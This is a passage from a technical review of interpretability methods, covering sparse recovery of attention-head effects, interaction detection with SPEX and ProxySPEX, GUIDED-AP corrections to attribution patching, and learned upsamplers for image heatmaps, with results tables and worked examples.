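| Head 1 alone, then both heads | 2, 3 | (2, 1) |

The error is 0 in the first design, 0.25 in both readings of the second, and 0 in one reading of the third and 1 in the other. Repeating the experiments returns the same numbers, so averaging doesn't remove these errors. The third design assigns an effect of 1 to an inert head even though it has no small singular values (its smallest is 0.62). Patching each head alone gives the correct separate effects but doesn't measure the interaction.

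Many of the classical guarantees still hold here, because they assume only that the error is limited in size, not that it is random. Demanet and Nguyen allow any error of size σ, including the worst case. But σ is no longer a fixed property of the instrument, so the experimenter has to bound it again for each design. Erramilli writes the error limit for a recovered map as the product of how much the inversion magnifies errors and how large w can be. Changing more components per experiment can lower the magnification, because each component then appears in more readings. But if each component still moves by the same amount, changing more of them also pushes the activations further from their normal state, where the network's response is more curved, which may raise σ.

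Curvature and interactions also complicate the choice of λ. Matching the misfit to the noise requires knowing the size of the noise. Repeated runs on different prompts measure the sampling error but not the error from curvature and interactions, which is the same every time. An experimenter who sets λ from the sampling error alone will make the map fit structure it can't represent.

Adding a column for each of GPT-2 small's 10,296 pairs of heads gives A 10,440 columns and makes the interactions part of the map instead of the error. Finding 15 effects among these columns would take on the order of 15 × ln(10,440/15) ≈ 98 experiments, but only if the larger matrix also meets the conditions for sparse recovery. Erramilli warns that a design can meet them for single components and fail them for pairs. If two heads are always switched on and off together, the column for their product is identical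 to each head's own column, and no regulariser can be used to determine from the readings whether the effect belongs to either head or to the pair.

The blur in a heatmap is also only roughly known. *Short-and-Sparse Deconvolution* (Lau, Qu and colleagues, 2019) studies recovery when both the blur and the sources are unknown. Shifting the blur to the right and the sources to the left by the same distance gives identical data, and so does doubling one and halving the other. Even a perfect reconstruction would therefore leave the position and strength of the heat undetermined. The paper also notes that smoother blurs require sparser sources. The bell-shaped influence of pixels on a late cell of an image classifier is a smooth blur, so its heatmaps are hard to sharpen even when the network relies on only a few places in the picture.

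## How well has regularised inversion worked on trained networks?

Sparse recovery requires that only a few components have large effects, and that those effects roughly add up when one experiment changes several components at once. Nobody can tell in advance whether a trained network meets these conditions. Researchers have tried the method on attention heads, the words of a prompt and image heatmaps, and in most cases they could compare its results with a slower search or a known answer.

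### Finding attention heads with random knockouts

Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, looked for the heads that a model needs for a single ability, such as solving maths problems. (Compressed sensing is the engineering term for sparse recovery from few measurements.) One of their models, Llama-3.1-8B, has 1,024 heads. A greedy search switches off each head in turn, removes the one whose absence harms performance most, and repeats with the rest. Finding five heads this way takes about 5 × 1,024 = 5,120 evaluations, each running the model on a set of test questions.

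Their method needs 100 to 400 evaluations:

1. Pick a set of heads, usually 1 to 5% of the total, and set their outputs to zero.
2. Measure the model's accuracy on about 100 questions from the task.
3. Repeat with other sets.
4. Fit a lasso that explains the accuracies as the intact model's accuracy plus one effect per head.
5. Take the five heads with the most negative effects.

For 5 heads among 1,024, the theoretical estimate k ln(N/k) is about 27 evaluations, up to a constant factor, so 100 evaluations is plausible.

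Bair and colleagues compared two ways of choosing which heads to switch off in each evaluation. The random design switches off each head independently with a probability of 2%. Over 100 evaluations, a given head has a 13% chance (0.98¹⁰⁰) of never being off. About 136 of the 1,024 heads would then have a column of zeros, and the data would contain no information about them. The balanced design switches every head off about equally often, which is twice in this case.

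Even with balancing, two heads have identical columns if they are off in the same two evaluations. If the pairs of evaluations are random, about 19% of heads have the same column as another head. At the smallest setting Bair and colleagues recommend, 100 evaluations with 1% of heads off in each, each head is off once, along with about nine others, and the lasso cannot tell these heads apart.

The table shows how far Llama-3.1-8B's performance fell after removing the five heads each method found. The scale runs from 0 to 100, and the number of evaluations is in brackets. The one-pass search tests each head once and takes the top five.

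| Ability | Greedy search | One-pass search | Lasso, random design | Lasso, balanced design |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maths word problems | 55.4 (5,120) | 47.9 (1,024) | 39.5 (200) | 48.4 (100) |
| Writing code | 20.0 (5,120) | 17.0 (1,024) | 9.4 (200) | 16.0 (200) |
| Swearing | 87.5 (5,120) | 59.9 (1,024) | 85.4 (400) | 85.4 (200) |
| Rhyming | 59.3 (5,120) | 43.4 (1,024) | 28.3 (100) | 34.5 (100) |

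The greedy search found the most damaging heads for every ability. The balanced design nearly matched it on maths, code and swearing, but not on rhyming, using a small fraction of the evaluations. It did at least as well as the random design every time. The maths figure of 48.4 slightly overstates the balanced design's performance, since the average over three random seeds was 40.6.

The advertised saving of up to 50 times comes from comparing 100 evaluations with 5,120. Compared with the one-pass search, the saving is about 10 times. Neither figure includes the search for good settings. Bair and colleagues recommend starting with 100, 200 and 300 evaluations, each with 1, 2 and 5% of heads switched off. Those nine combinations take 1,800 evaluations, more than the one-pass search needs. Reusing settings would spread these evaluations over several tasks, but the best settings for Llama-3.1-8B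 differed between maths, code and rhyming.

### What the recovered heads show

Across six Llama and Qwen models, removing five heads lowered accuracy on maths word problems by 23 to 61 points, while average accuracy on four general benchmarks fell by at most 1.3 points. In Qwen-2.5-7B, maths accuracy fell from 82.6% to 22.1%. Removing five random heads from Llama-3.1-8B lowered accuracy on the same problems by only about 6 points. The effect on code varied more, from 7 points in the smallest Llama model to 49 in the smallest Qwen model, and general accuracy fell by up to 3.7 points. The heads also affected other tests of the same ability. Removing those found with word problems lowered accuracy on plain arithmetic by 60 points.

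The side effects are small partly because Bair and colleagues removed any "universal heads", which every task depends on, from the lists of heads the lasso returned. Switching off one of these, head 1.29 in Llama-3.1-8B, lowered average maths accuracy by 81 points and general accuracy by 38. Universal heads also violate the assumption that effects add. With head 1.29 off, accuracy on word problems is already close to 1%, so switching off a maths head as well can hardly lower it further, but the additive model predicts the full extra loss.

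The task-specific heads are necessary but not sufficient. In preliminary experiments, Bair and colleagues kept these heads and switched off most of the others, and the model did poorly. Their map therefore shows heads whose removal damages the ability, but other parts of the model also do some of the computation.

The method localises an ability more finely when the effect is stronger. For maths, all four methods in the table found heads 16.21 and 15.13. Removing these two lowers accuracy by 35 points. Earlier research on arithmetic had identified both, one attending to the first number in an expression and the other to the second. The rest of the list is much less stable. Of the five heads that ranked highest in the one-pass search, the balanced design found on average 1.7 with 100 evaluations and 2.7 with 300. For code, swearing and rhyming, the four lists of five had only one head in common.

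According to Bair and colleagues, the lists overlap little because only a few heads matter, and the remaining places on each list go to heads with weak effects. Those effects are also hard to measure. The change in maths accuracy from removing five random heads had a standard deviation of 5.8 points, and each evaluation switches off about 20 heads at once. That variation can easily hide an effect of 2 or 3 points.

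### A small map with a known answer

Erramilli tested recovery on a map small enough to measure in full. The network was the small transformer trained on artificial sequences, and its map had 32 entries, one for each combination of layer and token position. Erramilli patched all 32 separately to get a reference map, then changed several at a time and tried to reconstruct the map from the combined responses.

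The reconstruction used orthogonal matching pursuit, a sparse-recovery method that builds the map one component at a time. It picks the component whose column best matches the readings, fits its effect, and repeats the process on what is left. With 12 measurements, it kept four entries and produced a map that had a correlation of 0.989 with the reference and predicted new combinations with an R² of 0.935. Ridge regression needed 32 measurements, as many as patching every entry separately, to reach a correlation of 0.962 and an R² of 0.933. Choosing how many entries to keep required a separate validation set, so the sparse method probably needed somewhat more than 12 measurements in total.

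The sparse method did well because four of the map's 32 entries held 98.4% of its squared size, compared with 12.5% if all the effects were equal. Ridge cannot use this concentration. Twelve measurements of 32 unknowns leave a 20-dimensional null space, and ridge sets the part of the map in that space to zero. If the measurements are random, the part ridge can recover averages 12/32, or 38%, of the squared size.

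This saving matters less when gradients are available. In the same network, attribution patching with a single fitted scale factor reached an average R² of 0.960 on large changes, compared with 0.969 for sparse recovery from 72 measurements. Eight exact measurements were enough to fit the factor almost as well, with an R² of 0.948. Sparse recovery is therefore most useful where gradients are unavailable, for instance when the score comes from a tool or a person's rating.

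### Planted interactions

Erramilli used an artificial system to find out how many measurements it takes to identify interactions. The system has 64 components and 2,016 pairs, so the map has 2,080 possible terms. Four are non-zero: two single-component effects, one pair whose members have no effect alone, and one pair that imitates redundancy.

Even with 256 nearly noise-free measurements, every method without columns for pairs stayed below an R² of 0.5 on new combinations. With those columns, sparse recovery was nearly perfect. Erramilli then lowered the number of measurements while still requiring an R² of at least 0.95 and recovery of at least 99% of the planted pairs. Meeting both requirements took 64 measurements for changes of size 5 and 72 for size 8, whereas testing each pair separately would take 2,016. The rule of thumb k ln(N/k) gives 25, so the constant that the theory leaves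 out was between 2.5 and 3 in this system.

Hessian-vector products needed fewer queries. Together with one backward pass for the separate effects, 12 products were enough at size 5 and 24 at size 8. The products alone identified the right pairs but predicted new combinations poorly, with an R² of 0.36 and 0.60, because they omit the separate effects. This comparison favours the products, since the system is exactly quadratic and its curvature stays constant along the whole change. In a transformer the curvature can vary.

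As noise increased, estimates of the pairs' sizes became unreliable before their locations did. With 96 measurements and changes of size 5, the method identified pairs and predicted new experiments well up to a noise level of 0.01. At 0.05 it still found the right pairs, but its estimates of their sizes were too inaccurate to predict new experiments. With changes of size 8, the corresponding noise levels were 0.05 and 0.2. Larger changes tolerate more noise because a pair's contribution per unit of change grows with the size of the change.

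A researcher with noisy data could therefore trust a recovered map to show which places to test, but not trust its numbers. The test also gave the method the right units and a sparse map, which may not be available in a trained network.

### Interactions among words

Two methods from UC Berkeley look for interactions in real language models, mostly among the words or sentences of a prompt. They hide random parts of the input and record how the output changes. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Her acting never fails to impress". A method that scores each word separately assigns positive sentiment to "never" and "fails", although each is negative alone and only the pair is positive.

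SPEX describes the output by a Fourier transform over subsets, which gives each group of inputs one coefficient. For two inputs, let f(0) be the score with nothing hidden, f(1) and f(2) the scores with one input hidden, and f(12) the score with both hidden. The pair's coefficient is

F(12) = (f(0) − f(1) − f(2) + f(12)) / 4,

which is a quarter of the interaction as defined earlier for components. With 100 inputs there are about 75 million groups of five, so fitting a column for each is out of the question.

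Kang and colleagues avoid the search by designing the masks. Measurements with a structured family of masks give the sum of the coefficients in each of 256 bins. If few coefficients are large, most bins hold at most one of them. To find out which group a large coefficient belongs to, the method repeats the measurements with shifted masks. A shift reverses the coefficient's sign only if it changes the mask entries for an odd number of the group's members. The pattern of signs over many shifts identifies the group, and an error-correcting code lets the method tolerate some wrong signs.

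SPEX predicted the model's output under random masking up to 20% better than methods that score inputs separately. The test used 10,000 masks per prompt, on prompts of up to about 1,000 inputs. On a question-answering task, SPEX also recovered more of the sentences that people had marked as necessary for the answer than other interaction methods did. This is weaker evidence than the prediction test, because a model need not use the sentences that a person would. Kang and colleagues warn that SPEX can fail if the interactions are not sparse.

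SPEX also needs many runs, about 20,000 for 100 inputs. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) cuts this roughly tenfold by adding an assumption, based on the observation that when a group of three inputs interacts strongly, its pairs usually do too. In two tasks, removing one member from a strong group left another strong group more than 80% of the time.

ProxySPEX hides random subsets of the inputs and fits gradient-boosted trees to the resulting outputs. These are sums of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before it. A tree splits on one input and then on a second within that branch, so it finds a pair easily if one member has an effect of its own. Butler and colleagues then convert the trees into Fourier coefficients, of which about 200 are enough. On average, ProxySPEX predicted outputs about 15 to 25% better than the lasso. As they added runs, ProxySPEX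 kept improving but the lasso stopped, as one would expect if the lasso was missing necessary columns.

The assumption is less restrictive than it sounds. The earlier pair changes the score by 2 only when both components are patched, but if half of the runs patch one of them, patching the other raises the score by 1 on average, so the trees can split on it. The trees fail when the effect of one input reverses depending on the other. For example, if the score changes only when exactly one of two inputs is hidden, each input's average effect is zero. In a simulation with ten random five-way interactions of this kind and no smaller ones, the trees did poorly.

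### Do interactions among heads matter?

Butler and colleagues also applied ProxySPEX to attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They took three adjacent layers (96 heads) at a time and measured accuracy on 120 history questions with random subsets of those heads switched off. They used 5,000 such measurements to choose which heads to keep in a pruned model. On 111 new questions, the models pruned with ProxySPEX were more accurate than those pruned with the lasso or with the best of 5,000 random subsets. Interactions between heads, especially within a layer, accounted for more of the variation in the last layers than in the first.

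The 5,000 random subsets required more evaluations than testing all 96 heads and all 4,560 pairs, which would take 4,656. But the subsets also covered larger groups, and they measured how heads behave when about half of their neighbours are missing, which is the relevant condition for heavy pruning.

Bair and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about interactions, at least for their purpose. On maths problems in Llama-3.1-8B, the lasso with 300 evaluations of the whole model found heads whose removal lowered accuracy by 41.1 points. Removing the heads that ProxySPEX found with 500 evaluations lowered it by 41.9 points. ProxySPEX searched only layers 14 to 16, which made its task easier because those layers contain heads 15.13 and 16.21. It also had only a tenth of the measurements that Butler and colleagues used, far fewer than the method is meant to have.

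The two findings are compatible. Bair and colleagues typically switched off about 20 heads scattered over 32 layers to find the few strongest. Butler and colleagues switched off about 48 heads in three adjacent layers to predict what the remaining heads could do. The more heads an experiment switches off in the same part of the network, the more the remaining heads' effects depend on which ones are off. An additive fit can therefore be good enough to find the strongest heads but still be a poor guide to pruning.

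### Inverting the grid behind a heatmap

Inverting a heatmap is a different kind of problem, because each pixel in the unknown map has neighbours and the blur comes from a known reduction in size. *Augmented Grad-CAM* (Morbidelli, Carrera and colleagues, 2020) used the fact that shifting a picture moves it relative to the grid of cells. Suppose a row of pixels has heats 0, 1, 1, 0, 0 and each cell averages two pixels. The first two cells both have a value of 0.5, as they would if every pixel had heat 0.5. After a shift of one pixel, one cell covers both hot pixels and has a value of 1, which rules out the uniform row.

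The method makes 99 rotated and shifted copies of a picture and computes a Grad-CAM map for each, and for the original. It then searches for one detailed map that reproduces all 100 coarse maps when it is rotated and shifted in the same ways and then shrunk. The search uses a total-variation penalty, plus a small ridge penalty to stabilise the calculation.

Using the classifier VGG-16 on a standard photograph benchmark, Morbidelli and colleagues drew a box around the hottest connected region and compared it with the true box.

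| Method | Top-1 localisation error | Top-5 localisation error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single Grad-CAM map | 0.591 | 0.497 |
| Average of the 100 enlarged maps | 0.596 | 0.503 |
| Maximum of the 100 enlarged maps | 0.582 | 0.486 |
| Inversion with total variation | 0.573 | 0.475 |

The top-1 error counts only the network's first guess at the class, while the top-5 error allows five guesses. Inversion lowered the top-1 error by 1.8 percentage points, and taking the maximum at each pixel lowered it by half as much. Morbidelli and colleagues set the weights of the two penalties by hand to get good-looking maps on five pictures, and did not test how much the result depends on them. A box also gives little information about fine detail inside an object, which the method was meant to show.

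The penalties strongly influence the result. Even if each coarse map had 14 × 14 cells, 100 maps would supply only 19,600 readings for the 50,176 pixels of a 224 × 224 picture, so most of the finest detail would come from the assumption of flat regions. The blur model is also too simple because it ignores each cell's wide receptive field, and shifting the picture does not correct for this.

The inversion also assumes that the network responds to the shifted picture as it does to the original. Morbidelli and colleagues point out that this is not quite true and regard the differences between the copies as extra information, but their equation has no term for them. If rotating a picture of a dog makes the network rely on the ear instead of the muzzle, the inversion has to fit a single map to both responses, and the result describes neither picture.

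Later work has mostly sharpened heatmaps by other means. According to *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*, Augmented Score-CAM applied the idea of altered copies to a method that does not use gradients, with better reported localisation and human ratings than the original. Poly-CAM combines early and late layers, as RefineCAM does. Finer-CAM changes the score to explain the difference between the target class and a similar class, so that features common to both cancel. This resembles the logit difference in patching and works best when the network could confuse the two classes. None of these methods recovers detail by assuming that the map is sparse or has sharp edges.

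### When no small set exists

Lasso ranks components even when no small set of them is responsible for the behaviour. Bair and colleagues found such a case on a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the five heads it selected lowered accuracy by only 0.5 points in biology, 3.2 in chemistry and 2.6 in cybersecurity. Greedy searches did not find heads with large effects either, so the failure was not specific to lasso. The knowledge may be spread over many heads, or other heads may take over when a few are removed. In two smaller Llama models, removing a single head lowered accuracy to the level of guessing, but it had the same effect on a general knowledge test with the same format, so the head probably handles the multiple-choice format rather than the hazardous knowledge.

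The successful recoveries of heads and planted terms all involved a few strong effects: two heads that accounted for most of the maths loss, four entries out of 32, and four terms out of 2,080. The saving disappears quickly when the map is denser. If the omitted constant is about 3, as in Erramilli's planted system, recovering k heads among 1,024 takes about 3k ln(1,024/k) evaluations. That is about 80 evaluations for 5 heads, but about 1,020 for 225 heads (22% of the total), roughly as many as switching off every head separately.

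Neuron maps can be much denser than that. The smallest Gemma 3 model needs roughly 14,000 neurons on each token, and by the same formula, recovering them would take more measurements than the model has neurons. But about 100 neurons can control subject-verb agreement, and for a set that small, sparse recovery would still avoid most of the measurements needed to test every neuron separately.

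## Can a learned correction sharpen a map?

Regularised inversion fills in missing detail using an assumption that the experimenter chooses, such as sparsity, whereas a learned correction uses a rule fitted to data. The experimenter measures some effects exactly, compares them with estimates that take less compute, and uses the differences to correct the remaining estimates. The rule can range from a single number to a neural network with millions of parameters.

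### One gain for the whole map

The smallest correction multiplies every value in a map by the same number, called a gain. It suits gradient maps that are right about which components matter but wrong about how much, as when the network's response levels off for large changes. Suppose that a gradient map predicts responses of 2, 4 and 6 to three test interventions, and the real responses are 1.5, 2.9 and 4.6. If p is the prediction and y the response, the least-squares gain is

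g = Σ py / Σ p² = 42.2 / 56 = 0.75,

so every value in the map shrinks by a quarter.

In the small transformer that Erramilli trained on artificial sequences, a gain raised the gradient map's R² on large interventions from 0.818 to 0.960, almost as high as sparse recovery's. Eight measurements were nearly enough to fit the gain, and sixteen gave an R² of 0.955. The gain also carried over to new data, with an average R² of 0.959 when Erramilli fitted it on two batches of sequences and tested it on a third. It may not carry over to changes of a different size, because the response levels off by a different amount.

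A gain cannot add structure that the map lacks. Multiplying every score by 0.75 leaves zeros at zero and the ranking of components unchanged. Attribution patching ranked head 4.11 of GPT-2 small 27th on the indirect-object task when it should have been seventh, and no positive gain would move it up. A gain also cannot create an interaction. In Erramilli's artificial system with planted pairs, gradient maps predicted new combinations poorly with one gain or several.

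Erramilli generalises this to corrections with r adjustable numbers, such as a separate gain for each group of components. On the order of r well-chosen measurements are enough to fit them. If no setting of these numbers reproduces the network's responses, adding measurements cannot reduce the error below the misfit of the best setting. The practical rule is to fit the correction on one set of interventions and test it on another, then move to a richer correction only if the test error is above the noise and the richer correction reliably lowers it. The test set must be separate because an inadequate correction can still match the interventions it was fitted to, especially if they resemble each other.

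A gain therefore helps predict how far an intervention will move the output, but it doesn't help find which component is responsible.

### One offset for each prompt

GUIDED-AP, introduced in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026), corrects attribution patching estimates by adding a number to them instead of multiplying them. It relies on the errors of many components having the same sign on a single prompt. In about half of the cases in Gemma-2-9B, at least three quarters of the neurons in a layer had errors of the same sign.

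For one prompt and one layer of 14,336 neurons, the method has a budget of 256 exact patches and works as follows.

1. Estimate every neuron's effect with attribution patching.
2. Rank the neurons by the size of the estimate, divide the ranking into eight equal groups and draw eight neurons at random from each. These 64 neurons are the pilot sample.
3. Patch the pilot neurons exactly, and subtract each estimate from the exact effect to get its error.
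4. Take the median of the 64 errors.
5. Spend the other 192 patches on the neurons with the largest estimates outside the pilot.
6. Add the median to the estimate of every neuron that is still unmeasured.

The shift uses the median rather than the mean because a few errors are very large. If five pilot errors are 0.02, 0.03, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.90, the median is 0.03 and the mean is 0.20. The absolute errors add up to 1.02. Shifting by the median lowers the sum to 0.89, while shifting by the mean raises it to 1.39. In the experiments, the median did better than the mean in all nine combinations of model and task. The exact patches in step 5 correct the few large errors that remain after the shift.

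A fair baseline for GUIDED-AP uses the same running time to exactly patch the components with the largest estimates, without shifting any estimates. Compared with this baseline, GUIDED-AP lowered the average error in Gemma-2-9B by 17% on the indirect-object task, 20% on subject-verb agreement and 26% on fact completion. In Qwen3-32B, which has 25,600 neurons per layer, it lowered the error by 14 to 18% with the same number of patches, 256.

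The next table gives the total error as a percentage of the total size of the true effects, on a smaller set of 30 prompts per task in Gemma-2-9B.

| Method | Indirect object | Facts | Agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attribution patching alone | 1.47 | 1.83 | 1.40 |
| Exact patches of the largest estimates | 1.29 | 1.73 | 0.91 |
| Five-step Hessian-vector correction of 256 neurons | 1.31 | 1.76 | 0.93 |
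| GUIDED-AP | 0.95 | 1.23 | 0.72 |

Attribution patching was already within 2% here, so the percentages above are reductions of a small error. Replacing the 256 largest estimates with exact values still leaves most of the error on two of the tasks, so the error there is spread thinly over thousands of neurons. A shared shift affects all of those neurons, while the Hessian-vector correction affects only the neurons it is applied to. The Hessian-vector correction also takes about 170 seconds per layer, compared with 1.3 to 2.7 seconds for GUIDED-AP.

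The shift also makes little difference to which neurons look important. Both GUIDED-AP and the baseline found nearly all of the ten largest effects. Adding the same number to every unmeasured neuron's estimate cannot change how those neurons rank from most negative to most positive, so the shift improves the map's accuracy but not its resolution.

Some of the benefit depends on numerical precision. When Zhang and colleagues scored the same estimates against exact effects whose final step was more precise, the advantage on the indirect-object task fell from 17% to 10%. It rose back to 16% when the pilot measurements were equally precise. Part of the reason may be that a rounding error in the unpatched run shifts every exact effect by the same amount.

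The time saved also varies by task. To bring the average error below 1% on the indirect-object task, exact patching alone needed 2,416 patches and 16.4 seconds per layer, while GUIDED-AP took 2.1 seconds. On agreement, 32 exact patches were enough, and they took less time than GUIDED-AP. On facts, GUIDED-AP never got the average error below 1%.

A shift learned from the wrong sample can make the estimates worse. Zhang and colleagues also set the shift using the median over the 256 neurons with the largest estimates, which avoids a separate pilot run. Compared with no shift, this raised the error in eight of the nine combinations of model and task, and nearly doubled it on the indirect-object task. Neurons with large estimates have unusual errors that the thousands of other neurons do not share.

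### One offset for each component

Attribution patching's errors also recur across prompts. If it underestimates a head on one fact-completion prompt, it tends to underestimate the same head on others. GUIDED-AP uses this pattern to correct estimates averaged over many prompts. It makes 1,600 exact measurements of attention heads on 50 calibration prompts, averages the errors for each measured head, and adds that average to the head's mean estimate over new prompts, which need no exact patches. Heads that were never measured keep their original estimates.

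Suppose a head has exact effects of 3.0 and 2.6 on two calibration prompts, and the estimates are 2.5 and 2.2. The estimates are too low by 0.45 on average. If the estimates on new prompts average 1.1, adding this correction gives 1.55, while using the average of the two exact effects gives 2.8. If the true average on the new prompts is 1.5, the corrected value is off by 0.05 and the uncorrected average by 1.3, because the effects differ between prompts much more than the errors do.

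In the experiments, using the 1,600 measurements directly gave 5.8 to 14.9 times as much error as using them to correct the gradient estimates. The measurements covered only 10 to 28% of the heads, on an average of 6 to 13 prompts each, while the gradient gives an estimate for every head on every prompt.

The table shows how the error of the averages changed relative to plain attribution patching. In the last column, the calibration uses random Hessian-vector products instead of exact patches, which gives a rough curvature correction for every head.

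| Model and task | Heads measured | Change in error, GUIDED-AP | Change in error, curvature calibration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B, facts | 145 of 1,152 | −75% | −46% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, facts | 141 of 784 | −79% | −46% |
| Qwen3-8B, agreement | 265 of 1,152 | −19% | −12% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, agreement | 217 of 784 | −25% | +1% |
| Qwen3-8B, indirect object | 121 of 1,152 | +5% | −33% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, indirect object | 163 of 784 | +52% | −8% |

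The gains were large only on facts, and those on agreement were too uncertain to establish. In earlier tests of single prompts, the Hessian-vector correction helped least on facts, so measured errors may reflect something there that local curvature does not. But the two sets of tests used different models and error measures.

On the indirect-object task, the learned offsets made the averages worse. An offset helps only if it has the same sign as the head's true average error and is less than twice as large. If the true average error is 0.2, an offset of 0.3 reduces the error to 0.1, while an offset of 0.5 or −0.1 raises it to 0.3. GUIDED-AP spends its calibration measurements on the heads with the largest estimates on each prompt. A head's offset therefore comes from prompts on which the head looked important, and its error on other prompts may differ. Zhang and colleagues consider this selection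 bias the likely cause of the 52% increase. The curvature calibration avoids the bias by measuring every head on every calibration prompt.

For estimates on individual prompts rather than averages, GUIDED-AP switches off the offset when its calibration measurements are unrepresentative in this way. The offset was off in all such experiments. The method then uses the calibration data only to predict the size of each head's error, regardless of sign, and patches the heads with the largest predicted errors. For example, if a head's error is +0.5 on half of the prompts and −0.5 on the rest, its average error is zero, so an offset would not help, but an exact patch removes an error of size 0.5 on every prompt.

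Choosing what to patch in this way reduced error on the indirect-object task by 12% relative to simple exact patching in Qwen3-8B, but increased it by 29% in Qwen2.5-7B. Both comparisons used 16 patches per prompt and spread the computing time for calibration over 10,000 prompts. Where the offsets for averages helped, they made up for their calibration time after roughly 500 to 2,700 prompts. For an analysis of 100 prompts, exact patching gave better results for the same computing time in every case.

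Unlike a gain, separate offsets can reorder the components, so they could in principle correct a ranking. But Zhang and colleagues found that the offsets did not reliably help identify the ten heads with the largest average effects.

### Networks that upsample image features

For image models, researchers have trained whole networks to refine coarse maps. These learned upsamplers take an image model's features, which are the several hundred numbers it computes for each cell of its grid, and produce a similar list of numbers for each pixel. A heatmap method such as Grad-CAM can then run on the finer features.

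The model never computes fine features, so there are no correct ones to train on. *FeatUp* (Fu, Hamilton and colleagues, 2024) gets around this by using slightly altered copies of each picture.

1. Pad, zoom or flip the picture slightly, run the model on each copy and record the coarse features.
2. Apply the same alterations to a proposed fine map, and shrink each result to the coarse grid with a learned blur.
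3. Adjust the upsampler and the blur until the shrunken maps match the recorded features.

FeatUp's inversion is close to the one in Augmented Grad-CAM, but the blur is also unknown. FeatUp's simpler blur has nonnegative weights that sum to 1, which rules out doubling the map and halving the blur. One version of FeatUp fits a small network to a single image, with a total-variation penalty against spurious noise. The other trains a general upsampler on many images and then needs only one pass per image.

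Most later upsamplers use a simpler training target, the model's own features on a larger view of the picture. *JAFAR* (Couairon, Chambon and colleagues, 2025) runs the model on a picture and on a copy shrunk two to four times, then trains the upsampler to turn the small copy's features into those of the original. At test time the upsampler enlarges the grid 14 times in each direction, from 32 × 32 cells to 448 × 448 pixels, so the finest detail comes from extrapolating a rule learned only at coarser scales. *AnyUp* (Wimmer, Truong and colleagues, 2025) runs the model on a small piece cut from a large picture and trains the upsampler to match the result in the corresponding part of the whole picture. AnyUp also works on image models other than the one used in its training.

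### Where the added edges come from

Most of these upsamplers calculate the features of pixel p as a weighted average of the coarse cells q:

fine(p) = Σ w(p, q) × coarse(q)

The weights w are positive and add up to 1 for each pixel. The coarse values come from the model under study. The weights determine where an edge falls, and they come largely from the picture, because cells that resemble the pixel in colour and texture get more weight. *NAF* (2025) computes the weights from the picture alone.

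Suppose one of two neighbouring cells is mostly grass with a heat of 0.2, and the other is mostly brown dog with a heat of 1.0. Bilinear interpolation gives every pixel halfway between them 0.6. An upsampler might give a brown pixel there a weight of 0.9 on the dog cell and 0.1 on the grass cell, for a heat of 0.92, and reverse the weights for a green pixel, for a heat of 0.28. The map now has a sharp edge along the dog's outline, but the edge would look the same whether the classifier responds to the outline, the fur inside it or a collar.

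A weighted average also cannot exceed its largest input. If a small mark inside a cell supplies all the evidence for a class, the coarse value spreads that evidence over the cell, and no choice of weights can concentrate it again. Wimmer and colleagues acknowledge that a cell's list of numbers almost certainly contains information about where things are inside the cell, which averaging whole lists does not extract. FeatUp's single-picture version is not restricted to averages and can learn detail finer than a cell from how the model's features change between the altered copies, although it also takes the pixel colours as input.

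An experiment in *AnyUp* shows how much the picture contributes to the upsampler's accuracy. The task was to label the objects in photographs, scored from 0 to 100 by the average overlap between the predicted and true regions. Bilinear interpolation scored 59.48 and AnyUp 62.16. When Wimmer and colleagues computed the upsampling weights from position and colour alone, without the model's features, AnyUp still scored 61.97, keeping about 93% of its improvement over bilinear interpolation. In JAFAR the model's features mattered more. Removing their influence on the weights lowered the score on street scenes from 61.47 to 56.53, below the 59.37 of bilinear interpolation.

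In *PixelUp*, Singh, Nihal and Hoskere (2026) argue that upsamplers guided by the image let texture leak across object boundaries, particularly where an object and its background look alike. Their upsampler uses a second image model for guidance, which stays the same whatever model is under study. It beat NAF in 20 of 21 comparisons on labelling objects. When used to explain a classifier, however, the resulting map combines the classifier's coarse evidence with the second model's estimate of where objects begin and end.

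Sharpening features can also make them unusable by a readout made for the original features. Wimmer and colleagues took a simple readout for the coarse features of the image model DINOv2 and applied it, unchanged, to upsampled ones. It scored 39.73 with bilinear interpolation but 4.27 with LoftUp, an upsampler whose training uses outlines from a separate segmentation model. A new readout trained on LoftUp's features scored 42.02, so the information was present in a form the old readout could not use. The test with the unchanged readout is the relevant one for heatmaps, because a heatmap explains the classifier's existing readout. On that test, AnyUp scored about 1.1 points higher than interpolation, and JAFAR scored slightly lower than interpolation.

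### Do the sharper heatmaps explain the classifier better?

Object-labelling scores compare a map with human annotations. Fewer tests involve the classifier. One of these, average drop, measures how much confidence the classifier loses when the picture is masked with the heatmap, so lower is better. Fu and colleagues reported an average drop of 10.24 for bilinear interpolation, 9.83 for the general version of FeatUp and 8.84 for the version fitted to each picture.

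Couairon and colleagues tested Grad-CAM with a combined score called ADCC, on which JAFAR reached 73.3 and interpolation 61.7. ADCC is the harmonic mean of three quantities: how little confidence drops, how stable the map is when the picture is masked with it, and how little of the picture it covers. JAFAR's coverage was 44.1, compared with 59.9 for interpolation. If the interpolated map had JAFAR's coverage and its other two figures stayed the same, its score would rise to about 72.3, so roughly nine tenths of JAFAR's advantage comes from covering less of the picture. The average drop in confidence, where lower is better, was 17.4 for JAFAR and 19.0 for interpolation. An older upsampler, SAPA, had a drop of 8.5, but its maps covered much more of the picture, and its ADCC was 55.4.

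According to *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*, F-CAM attaches a decoder to a classifier and trains it to produce full-resolution maps, using samples of foreground and background along with image priors (general assumptions about pictures). As with the upsamplers, detail that comes from the priors describes the picture and may not reflect the classifier.

### Component maps have no trained refiner yet

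No one appears to have published work on training a network to turn coarse patching maps into fine ones, for example layer effects into head effects. GUIDED-AP's formulas would allow a neural network in place of the offset, but Zhang and colleagues tested only constants.

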